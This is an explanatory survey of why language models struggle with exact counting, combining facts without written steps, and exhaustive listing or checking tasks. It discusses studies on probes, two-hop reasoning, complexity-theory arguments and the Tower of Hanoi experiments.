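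Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps, and some functions are hard to reach that way. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute the difficulty of learning parity to its sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so its sensitivity always equals the number of input bits. For majority, a flip matters only when the counts of 0s and 1s are nearly equal, so the average sensitivity over random 101-bit inputs is only about 8.

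Hahn and Rofin prove that if a transformer computes a highly sensitive function, its weights must lie in a very steep minimum, where a small change to them ruins the fit. The minimum gets steeper as the input gets longer. Training rarely finds such weights. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) adds that a transformer with randomly chosen weights almost surely fails at parity once inputs are long enough, whereas trained transformers reliably learn majority at moderate lengths.

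Writing out the steps makes the loss minimum much less steep. If the model writes the running parity after each bit, each step depends only on the previous result and the next bit.

This probably matters for ordinary counting too, because an exact count also determines parity, or whether the number is odd or even. A rough estimate can change smoothly as items are added, but the last digit of an exact count changes with every item. Models therefore probably learn approximate counting more easily than exact counting.

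### Letters inside tokens

Questions about letters have an extra difficulty because the model doesn't receive text letter by letter. A tokeniser might split "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model receives one vector for each piece. To count the r's, it must add the one in "str" to the two in "berry", and it must have learned both counts from its training text.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy et al., 2026) tested this on small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It used 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with right answers split equally among 1, 2 and 3, and took the next token as the model's answer. The models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers about evenly.

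But the models' early and middle layers did contain information about letter counts. Datta and colleagues read it using probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's internal activations. A few components in the last layers then lowered the probability of the right answer. So the tokeniser hides the letters, but in these models that was not the main cause of the errors.

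Splitting words into pieces explains even less about why models miscount whole words. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. Some lists contained common English words, and others random strings that took about four times as many tokens per item. All seven models counted the random strings more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points. The strings are also easier to tell apart, which may have helped.

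### How a model keeps track of line length

Models can count well when training rewards it enough. Many documents break lines at a fixed width, and to predict the next break, a model must track how many characters the current line already has. It receives only tokens, so it has to compute this count from their lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

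The model adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break and stores the total as a position on a curve in a space of a few dimensions. The curve is a compromise between storing the count as the size of a single number, which would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart, and giving every possible count its own dimension, which would use up a lot of the vector. Each feature along the curve is active over a limited range of counts, and together the features cover the line of text. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to place cells, neurons in an animal's brain that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot.

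Attention heads then "twist" the curve so that comparing the current count with the line width gives the number of characters left. Suppose the lines are 80 characters wide, the current one has 74, and the next word has nine letters. The word won't fit in the remaining six characters, so the model predicts a line break. The model represents its estimate of the space left and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by changing the model's internal vectors, and they also found strings of characters that disrupt the count.

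This task avoids several of the problems above. Lines are short, so the counts stay small, and an error of one or two characters matters only when the next word would end close to the line's limit. Wrapped text is also common, and each line of it is a training example. A follow-up on open models, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, found that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

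### Counts that do not reach the answer

When a model has to state an exact number, it can give the wrong one even though its layers still encode the correct count. Ait Hou and colleagues trained probes to read the count from the model's internal vectors at the point where it answers. When the model's answer was wrong, the probes still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with 11% to 26% for always guessing the most common true count.

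The wrong answers also differed between models. Qwen 2.5-32B often turned odd counts into a nearby even number. In one test, it counted every ten-item list correctly but only 5% of eleven-item lists. Llama 3.1-70B tended to undercount, and OLMo 2-32B favoured a few mid-range numbers. If the only cause were a loss of precision as lists grew, the models should have failed in much the same way.

A model can assign a high probability to a wrong count. For lists of eleven items, Ait Hou and colleagues supplied the first digit of the answer, 1, and measured the probabilities for the next digit. Qwen 2.5-32B assigned 88.5% to 2, which would make the answer twelve, and 11.1% to the correct digit, 1. These are token probabilities from one model at one list length, not a confidence that the model stated, but they are far from calibrated.

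A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. Ait Hou and colleagues tried to repair Qwen 2.5-32B's answers by reversing and halving the output of one late feed-forward block, which corrected 84 answers but made 182 right ones wrong. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested more directly whether models use the count, on six open models with 20 to 120 billion weights. When they changed the count that a probe reads at the last token, the answer almost never changed. The answer did change in three of the six models when they changed the count across the positions of the items, midway through the layers. The count therefore seems to affect the answer in at least some models, but not simply through the number that a probe reads at the last token.

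### How far current models can count

Dai and Fan measured the limit in 205 models, including recent commercial ones. They asked each model to count identical items in rows of various lengths, such as a series of the letter a separated by commas. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it answers correctly more than half the time. The median was 50 items. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, and the highest capacity was 627. Median capacity grew 1.6-fold between the earliest and latest models in the sample, while the amount of text a typical model can take in grew about 80-fold.

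Accuracy drops sharply at the limit, typically from above 80% to below 20% as the row grows by only a tenth of the model's capacity. Past that point, many wrong answers are round numbers, and others are off by a fixed amount. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors past its limit. The limit also depends on the symbols used. One leading model could count 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs.

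Dai and Fan compared 77 models with written reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning used 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in counting capacity was zero. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) shows that a chain of thought allows perfect counting under ideal conditions, because the model only has to move to the next item and add one. But when all the items are identical, the model can't easily tell which one it has reached, so it can't match its written total to a particular item. Three of the models could follow long chains of pointers and do similar tasks well past their counting limits, because each step in those tasks has a name the model can find again.

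These are limits on counting without tools. A one-line program can count a row of any length, provided the model passes the original text to it. If the model has to copy the row into the program, it may also make mistakes in the copying. The two models Dai and Fan tested could copy a row exactly only up to a few hundred items.

The leading models now usually answer everyday questions correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. On average, those five answered all four variants correctly on all four tries in 85.8% of the groups. A model that was right 97% of the time and made its errors at random would do so in only about 61% of groups, so the errors must cluster on certain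 prompts.

Only part of this exam concerns counting. In one item, the model must count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the prompts include an image and that miscounted objects account for 23% of all wrong answers. This figure doesn't measure how often models miscount. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the scores don't apply to easy questions in general. A model can also miscount mugs because it fails to see one, even if it adds correctly.

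Other tests of counting in pictures are much harder. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), counting accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, and for 61.8% of the counting questions, none of eight models gave a correct answer in any of three runs. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found that models count too low and miss a larger share of the objects in more crowded scenes. Access to code doesn't always solve this, because a program also has to find the objects before it can count them. Three models that could write and run code failed every question about counting tangled loops.

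## Why do models fail to combine several facts or steps without writing them down?

Suppose John's mother is Helen, and Helen is a doctor. A language model may give both facts correctly when asked for each separately, but still get the profession of John's mother wrong when it answers in one pass. The combined question requires function composition, which means applying one lookup to the result of another. Researchers call it a two-hop question and call Helen, who connects the two facts, the bridge entity.

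The failure has four main explanations. The model may have too few layers, or too little information may pass between its token positions. It may find the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links two facts, only after the layers that hold the second fact have already run. Or its training may have included too few examples of combining facts.

### What one attention layer can carry

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that a single attention layer can't always combine two facts from its prompt. The prompt lists the mothers of n people, then the professions of n people, and then asks for the profession of one person's mother. If the layer has H heads, each returning d numbers of p bits, it must get some of these questions wrong when n log2 n is greater than H(d + 1)p.

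The proof uses three imaginary people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has to give the answer. All three know that the question is about John, but Grace and Faye can send messages only to Xavier. Grace can send "Helen". Faye doesn't know whose profession Xavier needs, so she has to send her whole list.

With n people and n possible professions, there are n^n possible lists, and telling them apart takes n log2 n bits. For eight people and eight professions, that is 24 bits. If Faye can send only 20, then on average 16 lists share the same message. If those lists give John's mother different professions, Xavier can't tell which one is right.

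In an attention layer, the list of professions plays Faye's role. Each head computes a weighted sum of vectors from the whole text and divides it by the sum of the weights. The professions contribute d numbers to the first sum and one number to the second, for a total of H(d + 1) numbers across all H heads. The layer sets the weights before it has identified John's mother, so it can't single out Helen's line.

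For example, a layer in Gemma 3 1B has four heads that return 256 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, that is 4 × 257 × 16 = 16,448 bits, too few to encode a list of more than about 1,550 people. A list of 3,000 people takes about 34,650 bits. For random lists, Peng and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least (n log2 n − H(d + 1)p)/(3n log2 n). This lower bound is 17.5% here and never exceeds a third. A real layer should fail on much shorter lists, because a weighted sum is a poor way to encode a list.

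A second layer removes the obstacle, since the first can retrieve Helen and the second can then retrieve her profession. Peng and colleagues also point out that their argument doesn't need two hops. After a long list of birthplaces, one layer must also fail on "where was Einstein born?", because the name has not yet reached the position of the last word. A head can retrieve the right fact only if its position already has the information that picks out that fact, and getting it there takes an earlier layer. The theorem therefore can't explain why models with dozens of layers fail on two hops.

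### Chains longer than the stack of layers

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a bound for any fixed number of layers. The proof needs no unproved assumption, unlike the result about five cups.

Chen and colleagues study a chain of L lookups. Each lookup uses the previous result and a value that appears only at the end of the prompt, so the model can't combine the lookup tables before it has read everything. The prompt also lists the tables in reverse order of use. They prove that L layers can't complete the L steps if H·d·p is at most n^(1/2^(4L)), where n is now the length of the prompt. A small network with L + 1 layers can complete them. A transformer whose positions could also draw on later text would need only about log L layers, so part of the difficulty comes from reading in one direction.

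The bound applies only to prompts far longer than any used in practice. For a single layer the size of Gemma's, H·d·p is 16,384, or 2^14, and the prompt would need at least 2^224 tokens, or about 10^67. For 26 layers, the required length is a number with nearly 10^32 digits. The theorem shows that each extra step can require another layer, but a model that fails on two or three steps is far from this limit.

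### Limited communication between positions

In *Lost in Transmission* (2025), Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that models pass far less information between positions than their architecture allows. They describe this limit with a simplified model of attention, the bounded attention prefix oracle.

Suppose the input is cut at any point into a beginning and an end. The model can carry across the cut a summary of the beginning, *a* bits long, which it has to prepare without seeing the end. It can also carry across up to *b* tokens from the beginning, which it can choose after seeing the end, though it has to judge each token separately. Nothing else can cross, but computation on either side is unlimited. Schnabel and colleagues call a problem easy if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of every length, and hard if not.

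| Problem | Class | What has to cross the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Find the entry at a given position | Easy | One token |
| Check whether two strings are equal | Easy | One bit and one token, which can be a mismatch |
| Follow a ball under five cups | Easy | Three bits, for the ball's current place |
| Decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s | Hard | About log2 n bits |
| Decide whether a path connects two points | Hard | At least about the cube root of the number of arrows |

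Sorting problems by how much communication they need differs from sorting them by depth. Following the ball needs very little communication but, as far as anyone knows, needs more layers as the list of moves grows. Comparing the numbers of 1s and 0s needs more communication but little depth, since a single majority gate can do it.

Schnabel and colleagues tested GPT-4o and models from the Claude and Gemini families without written reasoning, using 100 random examples of each problem at each length. Most models stayed accurate on the easy problems as the inputs grew. On the hard ones, accuracy dropped quickly, and by length 200 no model did better than guessing. In everyday versions of the problems, models could likewise find one negative hotel review among positive ones but had trouble deciding whether most reviews were positive. They also had trouble tracing a variable through a chain of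 assignments in a program.

Letting models reason in up to about 250 words helped a little on the hard problems. Two reasoning models with no such limit, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did very well, sometimes using more than 10,000 tokens. Schnabel and colleagues prove that any solvable problem can be broken into written steps that each need at most two bits and three tokens from across the cut, though the number of steps may be impractically large.

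These results fit the prediction, but they don't show that attention lacks capacity. Comparing the number of 1s and 0s in a string of 200 digits takes only an eight-bit summary, and one layer of even a small model passes on over a thousand numbers. Small transformers can also learn this task through training, and Jin and colleagues' add-on made Qwen3-8B far better at tracing variables without widening any attention head. If models have a narrow channel, training seems to have left it narrow. Schnabel and colleagues say they don't know the cause, and suggest that a narrow channel might even help models generalise.

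Limited communication also does not explain the error about John's mother very well. Following a chain of lookups through the prompt appears to be hard in the basic version of the model, but it becomes easy once the model has several layers of attention, as real transformers do. Majority and path-finding remain hard even with several layers.

### Early evidence from trivia, multiplication and puzzles

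In 2022, Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap, which is how often a model gets a two-hop question wrong even though it can answer both component questions. They found a substantial gap in several models, which ruled out the simplest explanation, that the models lacked the facts.

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues (2023) tested models on three tasks that require longer procedures: multiplying multi-digit numbers, solving logic puzzles, and picking numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without picking two neighbours. Performance fell rapidly as the number of dependent steps grew. The researchers concluded that models often join solution fragments familiar from their training data instead of carrying out the whole procedure. Such a model does well on problems that resemble ones it has seen, and it can get many intermediate steps right but the final answer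 wrong.

The finding about fragments explains failures on small multiplications better than Peng and colleagues' account does. They connect these tasks to problems that probably don't fit in a fixed number of layers, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit, but multiplication is in TC0, so that limit doesn't apply to it.

### Facts that never appeared together

Trivia questions can make a model look better at combining facts than it is. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, and a model may have seen that name near hers so often that it can answer without working out the year. Yang and colleagues therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might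 have appeared together in training. It is hard to be sure they caught every one, because the training data contain trillions of words.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024, better known by its earlier title, *The Two-Hop Curse*), Balesni, Korbak and Evans avoided the problem by inventing 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four models on these facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 pairs, the training data included the two-hop question as well as the single facts, to teach the models to combine them. For the other 243 pairs, the training data included only the single facts, in 30 phrasings each, and the two-hop questions served as the test.

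The models learned the individual facts almost perfectly. They did well on new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer at once. Llama and Qwen gave the right answers about as much probability as they gave answers taken from other questions, so they weren't close to answering correctly.

Llama 3 8B did better at combining two facts when they had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt among ten unrelated pairs. It also did better when one fact was invented and the other was real. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught it that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled the new facts over 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, and it answered about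 20% of the two-hop questions without writing down the intermediate step.

Shortcuts can't explain that 20%, because nobody had written about these people before. Llama 3 8B therefore has enough layers for two lookups, so something other than a lack of layers must cause the chance-level result with invented pairs.

### When the second lookup comes too late

If a model stores Hay's birthplace in layer 10 but doesn't identify Hay until layer 20, it is too late to look up the birthplace. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran and colleagues looked inside models for this problem and found that the models often identified a bridge entity like Hay but didn't use it in later layers.

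Bad ordering doesn't seem to be the only cause. If it were, about half of all pairs should work, because the first fact would be stored in an earlier layer than the second about half the time. Balesni and colleagues got results at chance level. They tried to fix the order by training layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and layers 12 to 24 on the second, but this didn't help. An extra training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in its middle layers didn't help either. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

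Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation that fits these failures. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on made-up facts. The training data stated every fact on its own, but only some of the facts were also used in two-hop questions. After long training, the model answered new questions perfectly if both facts had appeared in other two-hop questions. Later in training, it also improved on questions where only the second fact had appeared in one. If the second fact had never appeared in a two-hop question, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long training continued.

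The failure occurs because the upper layers don't learn to look up facts that appear in training only on their own. When the question is simply where Hay was born, the lower layers find Showing, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output word. In the two-hop question, the lower layers find Hay, so the upper layers have to look up the birthplace.

Two tests supported this account. For single facts, a linear map could predict the final vector from the vector at layer 5 almost perfectly, which suggests that the upper layers did little more than convert that vector to another form. The map did much worse for two-hop questions. Zhang and colleagues also moved the vector for a bridge entity from one question into another. As training went on, the model gave the right answer after more of these swaps, so it was learning to represent the same entity in the same way across questions.

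They then repaired the failure in two ways. Training the upper layers on the missing second facts, with the entities supplied as internal vectors instead of words, improved accuracy substantially. Running one block of four layers twice did even better and worked for every combination of facts. The looped model has half as many separate layers to train, and whatever it learns about a fact on the first run is also available on the second. It still has the same eight layers of computation as the original, so too little depth can't have caused the failure in this experiment.

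The same account can explain why putting the facts in the right layers didn't help Balesni and colleagues, who also suspect such a mismatch. Their upper layers had learned Hay's birthplace from questions that contained the word "Hay", but in a two-hop question those layers get Hay as the result of an earlier lookup. The mismatch would also explain why the Scala questions worked, since their second fact was real and the model had probably seen it in many contexts during its original training. Writing out "Hay" solves the problem because it turns the result of one lookup into an ordinary input for the next.

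The account assumes that models find the first answer in lower layers and the second in higher ones. *Layer-Order Inversion*, a 2026 study of questions with two to four hops, casts doubt on whether large models follow this order, so a result from a small network may not fully apply to them.

### How many hops current models can do

Newer models are much better at combining facts without writing them down. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) built questions from real facts that rarely occur together, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. A model that always gave the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

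| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro are from runs with filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 300) after the question. Without them, Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Every model was at or near chance on four hops. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly and couldn't fully exclude hidden reasoning.

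Dependent steps were harder for the models than additional facts. When asked for the sum of two facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly 85.7% of the time. It can look up both facts in parallel and add them at the end. Its accuracy fell to 7.3% when it had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which requires another lookup that can't start until the sum is ready. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy dropped less, from 89% to 36%.

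Performance also depended on whether the facts were in the prompt or in the weights. When Greenblatt put the lookup tables in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and over 75% of those with four hops. Peng and colleagues' theorem concerns this setting, which a full model handles easily. The layers are the same in both cases, but attention can reach a fact in the prompt from any layer, while a fact stored in the weights is available only in the layers that hold it. This suggests that models fail because they store facts in the wrong layers, or in a form they can't use there, rather than because they have too few layers.

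But a model has to learn even this kind of lookup. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models trained from scratch on up to a trillion tokens of ordinary text. The prompt had seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three said that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and the last asked for a birth year that took two steps to find. There were three possible answers, and only the transformers with eight billion weights did better than guessing, at about 50% rather than a third. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage. Changing the wording or the mix of layer types didn't make any model reliable. These networks had more than enough layers for two lookups, so the likely cause is too little training.

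### A jump without much more depth

GPT-6 Astra also helps separate depth from the other explanations, because OpenAI says its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that, without any reasoning tokens, the model correctly answered all 1,000 questions in a test of chained lookups with up to ten hops, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. The questions come from a suite that Redwood Research describes in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

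Chains of remembered facts are still harder for Astra. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without*, wrote 24 new prompts, most of them multi-hop questions, and compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. One series asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one after whom a certain capital's airport is named. Each version describes the capital less directly than the one before:

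| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, so the exact numbers mean little, but the decline is clear. Subramani estimates that when some of the facts are fairly obscure, Astra can manage four or five hops and Sol two or three.

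Subramani suspects that the looping in Astra's design is responsible. A second pass through the same layers gives the model another chance to retrieve a fact if the need for it arose too late in the first pass, and the vectors it passes back carry far more information than a written token. This matches what Zhang and colleagues found in their small network. But Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, argues that making an ordinary model larger would also let it do more computation before writing each token, and OpenAI attributes the gain to a more capable model, not to looping. Nobody outside OpenAI has compared Astra with an otherwise identical model without loops.

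## What happens when a model is asked to list or check every possibility?

A chain of lookups is hard because each step needs the result of the one before. Listing every combination of some letters, or confirming that no route through twenty cities is shorter than a given one, is hard because there may be millions of steps, even though each can be trivial. Sikka and Sikka use tasks like these for much of their argument that, beyond a certain amount of work, a language model must hallucinate, meaning that it gives false or nonsensical information.

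### The argument from running time

A model runs roughly N²·d operations on a text of N tokens, where d is the length of its vectors. Sikka and Sikka combine this count with the time-hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965. According to the theorem, computers can solve more problems when given enough extra time. For example, an algorithm can answer some yes-or-no questions in about n³ steps that no algorithm can answer in about n². Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a prompt contains a task of n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than N, any model or agent built on one will "unavoidably hallucinate". They also count a right answer as a hallucination if the model reached it without carrying out the task.

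Part of this argument holds. A model that must answer yes or no in one forward pass has only the operations of that pass, so there are questions it can't always get right. But the theorem doesn't show that any particular everyday task is among them, so each example needs its own argument. The comparison between n³ and N²·d is also loose. Even if n is almost as large as N, n³ exceeds N²·d only once n exceeds d, which is 1,152 in Gemma 3 1B.

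The bigger problem with the argument is that the limit applies to each token, while an answer can have thousands. In a comment on the paper in the online forum Lobsters, the programmer Hillel Wayne compares the argument to saying that a processor can't sort a list because it does a fixed amount of work per clock cycle, when the processor can use more cycles.

### Listing and counting

Sikka and Sikka's first example is to list every string of k tokens that can be made from a set of n tokens. There are n^k such strings, so with two letters and a length of 20 there are 1,048,576.

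Each forward pass has to do only a little of this work. To get from one string to the next in alphabetical order, the model changes the last a to a b and every b after it to an a, so "abb" becomes "baa". A letter changes exactly when all the letters to its right are b's. One AND gate per position can check this, so a constant-depth circuit can compute this step however long the strings are.

A model asked to list every string of length 20 over a two-letter alphabet runs out of room for the answer. With one token per letter and one between strings, the full list takes about 22 million tokens. The largest context windows that Sikka and Sikka mention hold about a million tokens, which must cover both the prompt and the answer. The 1,024 strings of length 10 fit easily, because they take only about 11,000 tokens.

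They also claim that a model can't count these strings, because they regard counting as a variant of the listing task. Counting is far easier, since the answer is n^k and repeated squaring gives 2^20 in five multiplications (4, 16, 256, 65,536, then 65,536 × 16). The model then has to write only seven digits instead of over a million strings.

### Multiplying matrices

The second example is multiplying two matrices, which are grids of numbers. The product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries, and the schoolbook method uses n multiplications for each entry, or n³ in total.

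But the prompt has to contain both matrices, which together have 2n² entries, so N is at least about 2n². N²·d is then at least 4n⁴·d, which is more than n³ for every n. For two 100-by-100 matrices, the schoolbook method takes a million multiplications, and the formula allows Gemma 3 1B about 460 billion operations for a single token. Sikka and Sikka state that a model will fail when the matrices' dimensions exceed its vocabulary size. Gemma's vocabulary has 262,144 entries, and two matrices of that size would need a prompt of about 137 billion tokens. A real model would make mistakes on much smaller matrices, for reasons other than a lack of operations.

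The schoolbook method also isn't the fastest way to multiply matrices. The best known exponent for matrix multiplication was about 2.371 in August 2026, according to Bill Gasarch's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026). OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October and proved in November that it can't go any lower. The proof shows that an arithmetic circuit, whose gates add, subtract, multiply and divide whole numbers or fractions, needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. Nobody has proved the same for Boolean circuits.

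Sikka and Sikka also mention the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of n points in about n³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) gives a method that takes about n^2.9995 steps when the distances are whole numbers of moderate size. Ignoring constant factors, this saves less than 1% of the steps even for a million points, but it refutes the long-standing conjecture that every algorithm for this task needs about n³ steps.

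### Checking an answer

Sikka and Sikka also argue that one agent generally can't check another's work on such tasks, because checking would take at least as many steps as the task itself. Wayne objects that this confuses solving a problem with checking a solution. In a 3-SAT problem, for example, the time the best known methods need to find an assignment that meets every condition grows faster than any fixed power of the number of variables, but checking a proposed assignment only requires looking at each condition once.

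Matrix multiplication shows the same gap between checking and computing. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a way to check whether C is the product of two n-by-n matrices, A and B. The method multiplies B by a random column of n zeros and ones, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times the original column. For 100-by-100 matrices, the check takes about 30,000 multiplications, while computing the product the standard way takes a million. A wrong C passes at most half the time, so it passes ten independent checks less than once in a thousand. Each check takes about n² steps, so the new lower bound of n^2.25 for matrix multiplication means that checking a product, with a small risk of error, takes less arithmetic than computing it.

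The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through n cities, is a better example for Sikka and Sikka. Adding up the length of a proposed route is easy, but confirming that no other route is shorter is much harder. Sikka and Sikka assume that the checker has to compare every possible route, about 6 × 10^16 for 20 cities, without precomputed bounds, heuristics or approximations. This overstates the work required. A method from the 1960s, which stores the best way through each subset of the cities, finds the shortest route in about n²·2^n steps, or roughly 420 million for 20 cities.

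But that number more than doubles with every added city, and no known method gives a short proof for every map that a route is the shortest. If a model immediately answers that a route through 60 scattered cities is the shortest, it hasn't checked the alternatives, and a chain of thought of ordinary length would be too short to check them. The model could run a specialised program or truthfully say that the route is the shortest of those it tried.

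### Does written reasoning help?

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape these limits, because each step still comes from the same bounded computation and a single step may need more. This is a real risk if the model tries to do too much in one step. But every computer program is a series of tiny operations, so any task a computer can do can be divided into steps that each fit into a forward pass.

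Sikka and Sikka also argue that models get far fewer reasoning tokens than many tasks need. This is the strongest part of their case, and it is right for a list with millions of entries or a search through 2^60 subsets of cities. But the limit is on the length of the answer, and a developer can raise it or spread the work over many separate calls to the model. They accept that several models working together can do more than one.

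### The Tower of Hanoi experiments

As evidence, Sikka and Sikka cite experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The goal is to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks requires moving the top n − 1 out of the way, moving the largest, and then moving the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2^n − 1 moves, and the list of moves soon gets very long even though the procedure is simple.

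In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models had to write out every move, which a simulator then checked. For each puzzle size, the researchers analysed 25 attempts per model, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models.

On small puzzles, models without written reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Written reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds of model failed completely on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves.

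More surprisingly, the models' reasoning got longer as the puzzles grew, then started to shrink near the point of collapse, even though the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models failed at about the same puzzle size even when the prompt gave them the algorithm and they only had to follow it, so failing to find the method can't have been the main problem.

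### Objections about length and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) is the best-known reply. The AI model Claude Opus wrote most of it. The Decoder reports that Lawsen later called it a joke full of errors, but several of its points are easy to check.

Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. This can't be done with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues originally counted these cases as failures but have since dropped them. They note that the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, even though the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

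Lawsen also points out that large puzzles need very long answers. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. When someone repeated the experiment, a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop there to keep the answer short. A grader that accepts only complete solutions gives this the same mark as a failure to understand the puzzle. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though there were only a few trials.

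The program shows that the models know the procedure, but not that they can carry it out move by move. The length limit also doesn't explain why they failed at eight disks. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. But Shojaee and colleagues report that the models also made wrong moves early on, with the first error typically around move 40 of 255 for eight disks and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves for ten. They have also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks.

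Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position where the last one ended, so no answer had to be long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies took turns instead, they had trouble from four disks on. They often avoided illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

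In River Crossing, by contrast, the model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat that holds four people when the researchers used only solvable cases. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work. The length of a solution is therefore a poor predictor of how hard each step is.

### How small errors add up

Longer lists are also more likely to fail, because a single wrong move spoils the solution. The table shows how often a model would solve the puzzle if it got each move right 99.9% of the time and its errors were independent.

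| Disks | Moves | Tokens at ten per move | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 10.5 million | practically none |

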